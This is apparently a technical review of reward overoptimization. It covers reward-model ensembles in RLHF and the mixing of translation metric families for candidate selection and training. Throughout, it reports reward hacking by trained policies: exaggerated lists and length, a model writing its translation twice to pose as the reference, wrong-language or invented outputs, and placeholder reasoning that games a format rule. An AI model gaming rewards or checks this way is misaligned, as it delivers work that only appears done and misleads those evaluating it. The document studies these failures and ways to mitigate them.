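Using different fine-tuning seeds added 1.4 to 2.6 points, and using different pretraining seeds added another 1.1 to 3.6. The benefit of different pretraining seeds was clearer for summaries than for assistant replies. A prompted PaLM 2 model, which had not been trained on the preference data, also rated the pretrain ensemble significantly higher on summaries, but its ratings of the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on assistant replies. On summaries, one 3-billion-parameter model did as well as a pretrain ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models, so a developer might do better to use the same computing power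 for a larger reward model.

The gaps widened under reinforcement learning. These are the larger T5 model's scores for assistant policies trained on the smallest reward models, again with the mean as the rule:

| Penalty for leaving the original policy | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

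At the strongest penalty, the choice of reward hardly mattered. As the penalty weakened and the policy could move further, all three scores eventually fell, but the pretrain ensemble's fell last and by the smallest amount. With the two larger sizes of reward model, it did not fall at all. However, the T5 evaluator was trained on the same preferences as the reward models, and PaLM 2's evaluations showed more reward gaming than T5's. Ensembles still performed better, but Eisenstein and colleagues are less optimistic than Coste and colleagues that ensembles can eliminate overoptimization.

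Coste and colleagues also disagree about conservative rules, such as taking the minimum score or penalizing variance, with Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that the mean usually performed best or close to it and that the minimum was generally worse. In the latter experiments, conservative rules did slightly better than the mean only with the smaller models on summarization. Model size may explain part of the disagreement, because most of Coste and colleagues' proxies were smaller still, but the variance penalty also helped their largest ones.

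Taking the minimum score across an ensemble requires an extra precaution because reward models usually learn only from the difference between two answers' scores. Adding 5 to every score for a prompt changes nothing in training, so one member may score all answers to a prompt between 0 and 2 and another between 5 and 7. The minimum would then always come from the first member. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this with a small training penalty that keeps the two scores in each pair centred on zero.

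### Mistakes that every member made

Even pretrain ensembles did not prevent all gaming. In the assistant data, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected replies were lists. After reinforcement learning, lists made up about half of the replies from the policy trained on the ensemble and from three of the five policies trained on single members. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. Human raters had preferred slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying, and training greatly exaggerated both tendencies.

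In the news task, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. An entailment model checks only whether the article supports what a summary includes, so it never penalizes a summary for leaving out a figure. Training the model with another seed doesn't change that, and ensembles of either kind brought little improvement on this task.

The lists are harder to explain, since the preference data did not favour them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members' scores differ usefully on borderline cases but may all be wrong in the same direction on text far from their training data.

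*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a policy's gains on a proxy reward carry over to the true reward if the two rewards are close enough, and uses this to explain why averaging several proxies helps. But this result has a similar limit, because it measures closeness on average over the original model's outputs, which training changes.

### Cheaper and more varied ensembles

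Five reward models take about five times as long to score an output as one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this time by using a single model with three output layers that each produce a score. Under PPO, this model lessened the fall in gold score seen with an ordinary reward model. However, the three scorers share almost all their weights, so their scores can differ even less than those of separately fine-tuned models.

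*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the reward models' weights instead of their scores, much as rewarded soups average policies. This produces one model that takes no more compute to run than any of its members. On Reddit summaries, a policy trained on the average of six reward models beat one trained on the best single reward model in 79.4 percent of comparisons, as judged by the language model that had supplied the preference labels. Averaging ten models delayed reward gaming but did not raise the best result, possibly because the four additional models were less accurate. WARM also did better than ordinary score averaging, but the evidence is limited because Ramé and colleagues tested score averaging with only two models, given the compute it requires.

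Ramé and colleagues also explain why averaging weights might do more than save time. In their simplified model, a feature of the text affects the score through two sets of weights, one that detects the feature and one that values it. If a fraction p of training runs learn to use the feature, averaging the runs' scores multiplies its effect by p. Averaging their weights multiplies each set by p, so the effect is multiplied by p². A feature that 90 percent of runs learn drops only from 0.9 to 0.81 of its full effect, but one that 20 percent learn drops from 0.2 to 0.04, so quirks of individual runs nearly disappear. A feature that every run learns keeps its full effect under both methods, and the paper gives a preference for long summaries as an example of a bias that would survive.

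Weight averaging works only if the models share their pretraining. It therefore cannot use differences in pretraining, the source of diversity that Eisenstein and colleagues found most helpful. It also cannot combine a neural metric with BLEU or with an LLM judge.

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) create the variety inside one model. They copy some of its layers into eight "experts", one of which is always active while the others specialize in different inputs. After training on preferences, they merge the experts back into a model of the original size. The merged model scored outputs as fast as a single reward model, while an ensemble of four took four times as long.

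In tests with the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, a policy trained on the best version won 22.0 percent of comparisons with a policy trained on the mean of four seeds, lost 17.6 percent and tied the rest. Another version, which used fewer experts at a time, won only 11.8 percent against the mean and lost 17.1 percent. Gold scores still fell after their peak, but much less than with a single reward model. The baselines were also weak. In one accuracy test, a single reward model picked the preferred answer only 44.6 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected by chance.

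New human labels can correct errors that remain after training another reward model with a different seed. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used a gold model in place of human labellers to label the policy's latest outputs in each of four rounds. Overoptimization decreased from round to round, and training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds so far gave by far the best results. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth round, whether they used the latest reward model, combined the scores of all the reward models, or averaged their weights.

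### From seeds to metric families

Eisenstein and colleagues found that differences introduced earlier in training made an ensemble more robust. It does not follow that scorers with nothing in common would be better still, but different base models do bring different biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Llama-based model rated variants of "Freedom" highest and a Gemma-based one rated variants of "Love" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. Averaging the two models' scores might dilute both biases, but the study did not test this.

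In *BaseReward* (2025), adding a model with a different base to an ensemble of reward models for images and text raised the ensemble's accuracy on text from 80.7 to 82.7 percent. The added model was trained only on text, so the gain may come from specialization rather than diversity. Different base models also don't always prevent gaming. A policy in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) still gamed the average score from four different language models.

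The best reason to expect more from combining different families of metrics than from an ensemble of one kind is that different families can measure different things. Five entailment models will all miss the omission of a number from a summary, whereas ROUGE gives the summary a lower score if the reference contains that number. Metrics from different families may still make the same errors, however, since some, such as COMET-22 and CometKiwi-22, learned from the same human ratings.

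Families also differ in accuracy, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues' seeds hardly did, and a large difference can remove almost all the benefit of diversity. If two scorers each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.75, their mean has an error variance of 0.875. Replacing one of them with an equally accurate scorer from another family, at a correlation of 0.1, would cut this to 0.55. But if the new scorer's error variance is 4, the plain mean has an error variance of 1.35, and even the best possible weights only reduce it to 0.86, barely below the original 0.875.

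A comparison between a mixed ensemble and a homogeneous one therefore has to account for each metric's accuracy. The mixed ensemble could do worse because it contains a poor metric, or do better because it contains an unusually good one, and we wouldn't learn much about the effect of diversity from either result. The homogeneous ensemble should at least consist of copies of the mixture's best member.

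A scorer's accuracy on ordinary outputs may still be a poor predictor of how well it works under optimization. In one of Coste and colleagues' best-of-n experiments, the proxy reward model that predicted held-out preferences least accurately was the one that did not overoptimize, while some more accurate proxies did. With only five proxies, this could be chance.

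## Does mixing metric families help when choosing among candidate translations?

Kovacs and colleagues ran the human-judged test that comes closest to directly comparing a mixed ensemble with single metrics. They used the metrics to choose among finished translations, not to train a model.

Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google language model, wrote 128 translations of each source segment, and each of 17 metrics was then used to select one. Twelve were reference-based metrics, used for MBR decoding with the model's own candidates as stand-in references. The other five were QE models, used to rerank the candidates. The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model writes one translation by always taking the most probable next word.

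Kovacs and colleagues compared the results on automatic metrics for 14 language pairs. For six of the pairs, human raters also marked MQM errors in about 400 segments per pair. These were English into German, Hausa, Hindi, Malayalam and Swahili, and Chinese into English. The same rater marked every version of a given segment, so a strict rater lowered all the systems' scores alike.

### How selection by one metric changes the others

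The table gives average automatic scores for some of the selections. XCOMET-XXL is a large metric related to COMET, while MetricX is a separate family of metrics from Google. Higher scores are better for every metric except MetricX, where lower is better.

| Selected by | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | COMET-22 | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (greedy) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 57.2 | 26.4 |
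| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 76.6 | 50.3 | 18.1 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 76.6 | 50.4 | 18.5 |
| COMET-22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 78.1 | 55.3 | 23.2 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 85.7 | 77.8 | 58.6 | 25.8 |
| Mixed ensemble | 1.09 | 85.2 | 86.4 | 79.2 | 57.4 | 25.7 |

The translations selected by each metric scored best on that metric. Selecting by a neural metric usually improved the scores from other neural metrics but always worsened the lexical ones, and selecting by MetricX cut BLEU by almost a third. Selecting by a lexical metric did much less harm to the neural scores. chrF slightly improved all of them, BLEU left them about the same, and only TER, which counts edits, made them all worse.

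Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues found the same asymmetry with 256 candidates from a smaller translation model (*Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, 2026). Selecting by COMET raised COMET by 8.0 points but lowered BLEU by 0.5. Selecting by chrF raised COMET by 0.6 and BLEURT by 1.0.

However, the translations that MetricX selected scored higher than greedy ones on the neural metric XCOMET-XXL but lower on two others, COMET-22 and BLEURT. Both of these are in the mixed ensemble, so two of its metrics gave lower scores to translations that MetricX overrated.

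### What the human raters found

The mixed ensemble selected the candidate with the best average rank on MetricX, MetricX-QE, COMET-22, BLEURT, YiSi and four lexical metrics. YiSi compares word meanings through a pretrained model's vectors, much as BERTScore does. For African and Indian languages, the ensemble also included versions of COMET adapted to them. (An appendix lists CometKiwi-22 as a further member, probably by mistake, since the ensemble was limited to metrics that permit commercial use and the paper's other groups of this kind leave it out.)

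A second ensemble dropped the lexical metrics. A third used QE to cut the 128 candidates to 32, and then MBR decoding with MetricX, COMET-22, BLEURT and YiSi to choose among these. The QE step used MetricX-QE and, where it applied, an African version of COMET. The table shows the average error points per segment, so lower is better.

| Selected by | Total | Fluency | Accuracy | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
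| No metric (greedy) | 1.52 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| MetricX | 1.59 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| MetricX-QE | 1.77 | 0.33 | 1.06 | 0.38 |
| MetricX-QE, then MetricX | 1.53 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Mixed ensemble | 1.27 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Mixed, no lexical metrics | 1.28 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Mixed, two steps | 1.27 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Human reference | 1.80 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.48 |

All three mixed ensembles beat greedy decoding by about 0.25 points, or one minor error in every four segments. They had lower error totals in all six language pairs, although the gain from Chinese to English was at most 0.07. No single metric significantly beat greedy decoding in any pair, and in six cases a single metric did significantly worse. Kovacs and colleagues tested significance only against greedy decoding, not between ensembles and single metrics. But the 0.32-point gap between the mixed ensemble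 and MetricX is larger than the gap they tested between the ensemble and greedy decoding.

Automatic evaluation would have hidden much of this. Translations selected by MetricX-QE scored better than greedy translations on MetricX, both XCOMET models and all three CometKiwi models, yet the raters found more errors in the selected translations. These metrics come from two developers, so the errors they share are not limited to one developer's models.

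The human references did worst. Either the references are poor or Gemini had become better than the human translators, and in both cases a reward that compares outputs with such references would penalize some translations for being better than the references.

### Fluent but wrong

Translations chosen by a single metric were worse mainly in accuracy. From Chinese to English, MetricX reduced fluency errors from 0.42 points with greedy decoding to 0.28, but raised accuracy errors from 1.72 to 2.57. The mixed ensemble had 0.37 points for fluency errors and 1.80 for accuracy errors, so it avoided most of MetricX's accuracy loss, but its translations were no more accurate than greedy ones. Over all six language pairs, however, the ensemble reduced accuracy errors from 0.80 to 0.70.

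In one example, a customer describes calling a seller to ask whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers that it hasn't yet but can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock, which the rater gave 10 penalty points for inaccuracy. XCOMET-XXL scored this translation 1.000 and the correct greedy translation 0.999, a meaningless difference that was still enough to rank the wrong one higher. COMET-22 and CometKiwi-23-XXL both scored the wrong translation clearly lower than the greedy one. The mixed ensemble selected "The seller said not yet, it will be shipped in the afternoon", which received two penalty points for fluency and none for accuracy.

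Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MetricX misses such errors because it does not take the source as input. MBR decoding can therefore favor invented content that many candidates share. This can't be the whole explanation, because MetricX-QE does take the source as input, and its selections had even more accuracy errors (1.06 points against 0.98). CometKiwi-23-XXL, which also uses the source, raised accuracy errors to 2.25 points in translations from Chinese. The metrics may have learned to reward fluent text too much.

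Earlier studies found that selecting by a single neural metric improved translations in human evaluation. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that those gains came mostly from fluency and style, which modern language models already handle well, leaving little room for improvement to offset the loss of accuracy. They also considered whether unfamiliar kinds of text, such as social media posts, had made the metrics less reliable, but found no clear effect.

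### Size, lineage and lexical metrics

The mixed ensembles were both larger and more varied than the pair of MetricX models, so the totals of 1.27 and 1.53 do not by themselves show that diversity helped. The pair is also an awkward control because MetricX-QE and MetricX share a developer and lineage but belong to different families, since one uses the source and the other a reference. Combining these two families brought no gain over greedy decoding.

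The two-step ensemble can be compared more closely with the MetricX pair because, for four of the language pairs, the two methods differed only in their second step. In that step, the MetricX pair used MetricX alone to select a translation, while the ensemble combined it with COMET-22, BLEURT and YiSi (and, for Hindi and Malayalam, a COMET model for Indian languages).

| Language pair | Greedy | MetricX-QE, then MetricX | MetricX-QE, then mixed |
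|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 2.22 | 2.13 | 1.69 |
| Chinese–English | 2.56 | 2.81 | 2.55 |
| English–Hindi | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| English–Malayalam | 1.74 | 1.84 | 1.39 |

Adding metrics from other lines reduced errors in all four. Adding four more copies of MetricX with different seeds might also have helped, but nobody tested this. There is some evidence, though, that size alone was not the reason. For two language pairs, raters also marked the translations chosen by a 14-metric ensemble, which added five models from the COMET line to the nine metrics in the mixed ensemble. The larger ensemble scored 2.07 for German and 2.43 for Chinese, against 1.89 and 2.49 for the smaller one. Adding five models related to a metric already in the ensemble brought no consistent gain, as the variance formula would predict, but the differences are too small to establish much.

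The mixed ensemble also has to beat its best single metric. The only evidence comes from the same two pairs, where COMET-22 alone scored 2.07 and 2.65, better than either MetricX model. The mixed ensemble improved on COMET-22 by 0.18 and 0.16 points. BLEURT and YiSi might have done better still, but the raters never saw the translations they selected. Kovacs and colleagues checked how well the scores from metrics whose selections were not rated matched the human marks. They found no likely winner except perhaps XCOMET-XL, which is not in the mixed ensemble. However, they could only check translations that other systems had selected, which are a biased sample.

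Dropping the lexical metrics changed the total from 1.27 to 1.28, so the gain seems to come from mixing neural metrics with different origins and hardly at all from word overlap. But this result may not carry over to training. With a good reference, chrF and BLEU would add outside information about what the sentence means, but in MBR decoding they have no human reference.

Selecting from 128 candidates is also weak optimization compared with training. Whatever the metric, it can make a given translation at most 128 times as likely. An exploit that the model writes once in a million samples would therefore appear at most once in about 7,800 sentences.

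The study's remaining limits are ordinary. All the translations came from one model, only one rater marked each segment, and the raters saw translations chosen by only one of the rank-based rules, average rank. The worst-rank version of the same ensemble scored about as well as the average-rank version on most neural metrics and slightly worse on lexical ones.

### Stronger selection with one metric

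Later work has mostly studied single metrics with more candidates. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5 models of five sizes write up to 1,024 translations and selected the one with the highest CometKiwi-22 score. Four bilingual annotators then rated 50 English–Japanese segments per condition from 0 to 100. With 1,024 candidates instead of one, the average rating rose from 45.7 to 62.2 for the smallest model and from 69.4 to 74.6 for the largest.

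This appears to contradict Kovacs and colleagues, who found no general benefit from a single metric, but the two studies used different baselines. Tan and colleagues compared the selected translation with one random sample, which is often worse than a greedy translation, so part of the gain may come just from avoiding bad samples. The gain was also smallest for the largest model, at 5.2 points, which is consistent with selection helping less when the translations are already good.

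Their results for Icelandic give the best reason to keep a lexical metric in the mixture. As the number of candidates grew, scores rose on every neural metric, including those that compared the output with a human reference, but scores on BLEU and chrF++ (a version of chrF that also counts words) fell sharply for all but the largest model. The models were slipping into other languages. In one case, CometKiwi-22 scored a single garbled Icelandic sample at 0.30 and the winner among 1,024 candidates at 0.80, although the winner was almost entirely in Chinese. Mixing only neural metrics would not have prevented this. A lexical metric might have, even without a human reference, by comparing the candidates with each other, as long as most of the others were in Icelandic.

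But lexical metrics also raise false alarms. On the Japanese test, the 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 candidates got higher human ratings than the 14-billion-parameter model with a single candidate (67.4 against 60.2), while BLEU and chrF++ were higher for the larger model. A lexical metric may therefore work better as a gate against extreme cases than as a heavily weighted term in a sum.

### Ensembles in competition

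Two entries at WMT25 selected translations with several metrics. Guttmann, Rostek and colleagues (2025), in *Laniqo at WMT25 General Translation Task*, combined closely related metrics. They used a CometKiwi model to cut 128 candidates to eight, then chose among these by MBR decoding with XCOMET-XL. The XCOMET-XL score rose from 0.756 to 0.834, while the score on ReMedy, a metric from another group, rose only from 0.641 to 0.644.

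For Japanese to Chinese, their system came last of the 18 that human raters evaluated. Its small base model, with 9 billion parameters, must be part of the reason. Yet TowerPlus-9B, a system of the same size with almost the same overall automatic score, had only 13.3 error points, compared with 18.3 for theirs. Metrics from different families also ranked their system very differently. Among 41 systems, it came second according to a CometKiwi model and 32nd according to a GPT-4.1 judge, so including the judge when selecting translations might have changed the result.

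Tan and Monz (2025), in *Simple Test Time Scaling for Machine Translation*, used a more varied ensemble for the same language pair. They had Qwen2.5-72B write 512 candidates and selected the one with the best average rank on CometKiwi-22, MetricX-24 and their own ReMedy. These metrics come from different lines of work, but they belong to one family because all three were used without references. The system came fourth of 41 in the automatic ranking, which the organizers had warned might favour systems that rerank. Human raters placed it between 8th and 13th and gave it 8.6 error points, compared with 6.2 for GPT-4.1, which had ranked below it automatically. Tan and Monz acknowledge that their automatic rank may be inflated because the selection and the ranking used related metrics. No human rated a version that used only one of the metrics, so it is unclear whether the ensemble narrowed the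 gap between the automatic and human rankings.

A mixture of metric families can also produce misleading rankings. The automatic ranking in the WMT25 general translation task, which combined different families, placed Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair, but human raters placed that system considerably lower (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

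### Alternatives to an ensemble

Few researchers have followed up the ensemble result, partly because of the compute required. With 128 candidates, MBR decoding takes about 16,000 comparisons per metric for each segment. *Quit While You're Ahead* (2026), which studies how to stop generating candidates early, selects from up to 512 candidates using either COMET-22 or CometKiwi-22 and uses other metric families only to evaluate the results. It does not use MetricX for selection because it takes too much compute. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) calls mixed ensembles a promising remedy for metric bias but leaves them to future work.

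Soetedjo and colleagues try to get a similar benefit from one metric. MBR decoding produces a table with the score of each candidate i against each stand-in reference j. They approximate the standardized table by its k strongest patterns,

score(i, j) ≈ a₁(i) × b₁(j) + … + aₖ(i) × bₖ(j),

and average the approximated scores. With k at 1, 2 or 3, this discards scores that are unusually high for only a few references. When BLEURT did the selecting, keeping one pattern cost 1.0 point of BLEURT and gained 0.6 points of BLEU and 0.1 of COMET. When BLEU did the selecting, the method did not help.

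The method can only remove errors that vary from one reference to another. BLEURT overrates a text like the hotel review against any reference, which would raise all the scores in its row of the table evenly. The approximation would keep this error because it forms a strong pattern.

LLM judges can also select translations, but they have their own bias. *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, a 2025 study of metric interference, reports that Chinese-to-English MBR decoding with either of two older judges raised that judge's scores and lowered those of all the dedicated translation metrics. Without human ratings, it is unclear whether the translations got worse or the metrics undervalued them.

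More recent judges do well when checked against human ratings. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, compared ways of ranking eight translations of each WMT25 paragraph, each written by a different system. From English to Russian, the QE metrics with reported figures picked the translation that humans rated highest 11 to 18 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for random choice. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash picked it 36 to 37 percent of the time. From English to Chinese, the judges were only slightly better at picking the top translation (18 to 22 percent against 14 to 18), but their full rankings agreed with the human rankings much better than the metrics' did. Some of the competing systems had probably been tuned on such metrics, which would make the metrics look worse here than on ordinary samples from a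 single model.

Wu and colleagues had the judges compare two translations at a time and selected the candidate with the most wins. Reversing the order changed the verdict of these stronger judges in 10 to 18 percent of comparisons, so they ran each comparison in both orders. For the competition, they used Gemini 3.5 Flash to choose among 16 candidates per source text, which took 142 calls to the judge. They dropped the older metrics from selection and did not test whether adding one would correct some of the judge's remaining mistakes.

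## Does mixing metric families help when training translation models?

Human raters find fewer errors when a mixture of metrics, rather than a single metric, is used to select among finished translations. The evidence that mixing helps in training is weaker. Many developers train translation models on mixed rewards, but most check the results only with other automatic metrics. Where people did rate the outputs, they compared a model trained this way with one that wasn't, so these comparisons don't show whether a single metric would have worked as well.

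### BLEU, CometKiwi or their sum

*MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the simplest comparison. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to translate between English and Chinese, using one of three rewards: BLEU, a 2023 version of CometKiwi, or the sum of the two. The sum combines two metric families that have little in common, lexical metrics (BLEU) and quality estimation (CometKiwi).

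Each model had to write out its reasoning first and then the translation, with markers around each part. The reward was

1 + metric score if the format is right, and −3 otherwise,

with BLEU and CometKiwi both on a scale from 0 to 1. Training used GRPO and went once through 13,130 sentence pairs, which took about 1,600 steps. Feng and colleagues set the usual penalty for moving away from the original model to zero. This makes the experiment more informative about gaming, since little besides the reward itself held the policy back.

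These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model from English to Chinese:

| Reward | BLEU | CometKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 31.1 | 63.4 | 69.8 |
| BLEU | 40.1 | 64.6 | 70.2 |
| CometKiwi | 23.1 | 72.1 | 79.4 |
| Sum of both | 41.0 | 69.4 | 76.4 |

Training on CometKiwi alone raised CometKiwi by almost 9 points and lowered BLEU by 8. Training on BLEU alone raised BLEU by 9 points and barely changed CometKiwi or XCOMET. Training on the sum of BLEU and CometKiwi kept the whole gain in BLEU and about 70 percent of the gains in CometKiwi and XCOMET. From Chinese to English, training on BLEU alone lowered XCOMET from 85.0 to 82.1, while training on the sum raised it to 86.2.

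Training on the sum even produced a higher BLEU score than training on BLEU alone, for both model sizes and in both translation directions. The reason may be that BLEU often gives all eight outputs for a sentence nearly the same low score, which leaves the model little to learn from, while CometKiwi still gives them different scores. Duh and colleagues similarly found that tuning on two metrics gave a better RIBES score than tuning on RIBES alone.

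It is harder to tell whether the fall in BLEU under CometKiwi is gaming, because a good translation can still get a low BLEU score. In one published example, the source sentence is "Let's give it another hour or two to see what it does(n't)." The model trained on CometKiwi translated this well, writing a natural Chinese sentence about waiting another hour or two, which scored 72 on CometKiwi and 26 on BLEU. The model trained on BLEU wrote that they should let it "run" for another hour or two, a word that isn't in the source, and scored 45 on CometKiwi and 54 on BLEU.

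On XCOMET, which was not part of any reward, the model trained on CometKiwi alone scored 79.4, compared with 76.4 for the model trained on the sum. But XCOMET comes from the same line of metrics as CometKiwi, so it may share CometKiwi's mistakes. In the published version of the paper, Feng and colleagues add a check with Google's MetricX-23, on which lower scores are better. The CometKiwi-trained model scored 2.42, compared with 3.29 for GPT-4o and 3.08 for a Qwen2.5 model ten times its size. Either the small model had overtaken GPT-4o on this test set, or it had learned to write in a way that both lines of metrics overrate. The second is a serious possibility, because Kovacs and colleagues found that translations selected by MetricX-QE scored better on the XCOMET and CometKiwi models while containing more errors. Human ratings could settle the question, but Feng and colleagues used only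 automatic metrics to evaluate their models.

On English to Japanese, a language pair the models had not trained on, the model trained on the sum reached a BLEU score of 20.3, compared with 14.9 for BLEU alone and 14.1 for CometKiwi alone. The standard instruction-tuned Qwen model of the same size, which had no such training, scored 18.9 on BLEU, higher than both single-metric models. On XCOMET, CometKiwi alone again came first, with 72.0 against 68.5 for the sum. The results for the two other unseen pairs are less reliable, because the model trained on the sum has the same CometKiwi and XCOMET scores, to two decimals, for German–English as for German–Chinese, which looks like a copying mistake.

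Adding the two metrics together kept the model from sacrificing one for the other. This was not guaranteed, given how far apart the two single-metric models ended up. But a policy trained on two scores should be expected to raise both, and the experiment has no independent measure that favours the mixture and no control with two metrics of the same family. Feng and colleagues also tried the method on Llama and Tower models, which often gamed the format rule by putting short placeholder text between the reasoning markers without doing any reasoning.

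### Predicting BLEU instead of computing it

BLEU needs a reference for every training sentence, and references can be wrong or unusually worded. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to keep BLEU's benefit without depending on references during training. They work at Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, and wanted to translate colloquial subtitles into English.

The first experiment used a single reward model, trained to distinguish GPT-4o's translations from those of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. It picked the right one 99.5 percent of the time. But a policy trained on it began to add translations of things that nobody in the video had said. The reward kept rising, while GPT-4o's ratings of the outputs first improved and then got worse. The reward model's only examples of weak translations came from the original policy, and the new translations were weak in a different way.

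RIVAL therefore alternates between training the two models. In each round, the reward model learns to distinguish strong translations from the policy's latest outputs (and some older ones), and then the policy trains on the updated reward. With this reward alone, the policy's accuracy rating from GPT-4o, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose from 2.52 before training to 2.69 after the first round and 3.28 after the second. It fell to 3.06 after the third, although the CometKiwi score rose slightly in that round, from 66.3 to 66.5.

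Li and colleagues concluded that preferences alone constrain the policy too little, so they added BLEU as a further constraint. They gave the reward model a second output that predicts BLEU, trained to minimize the absolute difference between the predicted and actual scores. On news and other formal text, a policy trained with both outputs improved in all three rounds. From English to Chinese, BLEU rose from 31.5 to 39.4 and CometKiwi from 65.4 to 72.6.

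This is weak evidence for mixing, because Li and colleagues tested the preference reward on subtitles and the combined reward on formal text. The steadier progress may reflect easier material. The combined reward also did not prevent a slow decline in English-to-German translation, which was not in the training data. CometKiwi fell from 71.5 to 68.7 over the three rounds, though ordinary supervised training hurt performance more.

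A deeper problem with predicting BLEU is that the prediction does not use a reference. A lexical metric is useful in a mixture because it compares the output with a reference. The predicted score is based only on the source and the output, so in terms of its inputs it is quality estimation, even though it was trained to imitate BLEU. It also comes from the same network that produces the preference score. If a policy finds an output whose quality the network overestimates, the network can also predict a high BLEU score for it, even when the actual score would be close to zero.

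### Checking the language and the words

Most of the world's languages have few reference translations to compare with. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) developed WALAR, a training method that needs only source texts. They trained three models with it and tested LLaMAX in the most detail. LLaMAX is an open model with 8 billion parameters that covers more than 100 languages. The training data had 250 source sentences for each of 1,016 translation directions.

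Their starting point was MetricX-24, one of the most accurate metrics available, used without references. Its scores run from −25 to 0, with 0 the best. When it was the only reward, the policies found several ways to exploit it:

- The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, learned to write its translation twice. MetricX-24 can work with or without a reference, and it receives the source, the output and any reference joined together as one text. The second copy of the translation took the place of the reference and, of course, matched the first. The model did this in every output. Larger models did not.
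- Some outputs paraphrased the source in its own language. For an English sentence about the founder of a doorbell company, which the model should have put into Chinese, MetricX gave an English paraphrase −0.66.
- Other outputs were translations into the wrong language. A Japanese version of the doorbell sentence scored −3.59.
- Others added or left out content. A Chinese version scored −3.70 although it invented the claim that the company used doorbells to attract customers.

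In this example, an output that was not a translation scored highest, and the Japanese version and the invented claim scored almost the same.

WALAR adds two checks. The first is a word-alignment score, which compares the words of the source and the output through their vectors in BGE-M3, a multilingual embedding model. A source word and an output word count as linked if each is sufficiently similar to the other in context. Precision is the number of links divided by the length of the output, and recall is the number of links divided by the length of the source. Combining them in the usual way gives

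F1 = 2 × links / (length of source + length of output).

If a source and its translation have ten words each and eight links between them, F1 is 0.8. Adding four invented words that link to nothing lowers it to 0.67. The other check is a language detector, and the full reward is

MetricX + 20 × F1 if the output is in the right language, and −25 otherwise.

The four invented words would therefore lower the score by 2.7 points. An output in the wrong language gets the lowest possible score. He and colleagues had used a similar language rule with COMET-QE, but their only check on the content was a limit on length.

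Neither MetricX nor word alignment can replace the language detector. MetricX, like COMET-QE, does not receive the name of the target language. The word aligner relies on an embedding model that gives similar vectors to words with the same meaning in any language, so a Japanese word can match an English source word as well as the intended Chinese word does. Copying the source would score even higher, because every word would link to itself. The language detector alone missed outputs that mixed in words from another language, so Liu and colleagues added a second tool that finds and masks such words before scoring.

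The two scores work quite differently, and only MetricX was trained on human ratings of translations. They share this blind spot because both lack the same piece of information, so averaging them would not have reduced it.

The table shows what each part of the reward contributed. SpBLEU is a version of BLEU that splits text into word pieces the same way for all languages. XCOMET uses a reference translation here, and Liu and colleagues gave outputs in the wrong language the lowest XCOMET score. The two quality columns show averages for translation out of the main test languages.

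| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaMAX) | 7.7% | 83.0 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX only | 92.4% | 40.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79.1 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| All three parts | 4.4% | 65.2 | 18.1 | 70.3 |
| Human reference | 0.0% | 62.0 | | |

Training ruined the model until a language check was added, after which XCOMET rose 5 points above the untrained model's score. This is by far the largest effect in the experiment, and it came from a rule rather than a second quality metric.

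The benefit of adding word alignment is less certain. It brought the outputs close to the length of the references and raised spBLEU by almost 6 points, but XCOMET fell by half a point. Liu and colleagues state that the full reward was best on both metrics, but their figures contradict this. They attribute the low spBLEU without word alignment to the policy adding content. The average length of those outputs doesn't quite fit that explanation, since 79 tokens is well above the references but less than the untrained model wrote. XCOMET and MetricX may both be too tolerant of additions, in which case the gain in spBLEU reflects a real improvement.

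The same question arises in choosing the weight of the word-alignment score. Liu and colleagues tried six values on validation data:

| Weight | spBLEU | MetricX | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.9 | −4.38 | 73.6 |
| 5 | 18.3 | −4.82 | 74.0 |
| 10 | 19.2 | −5.17 | 73.4 |
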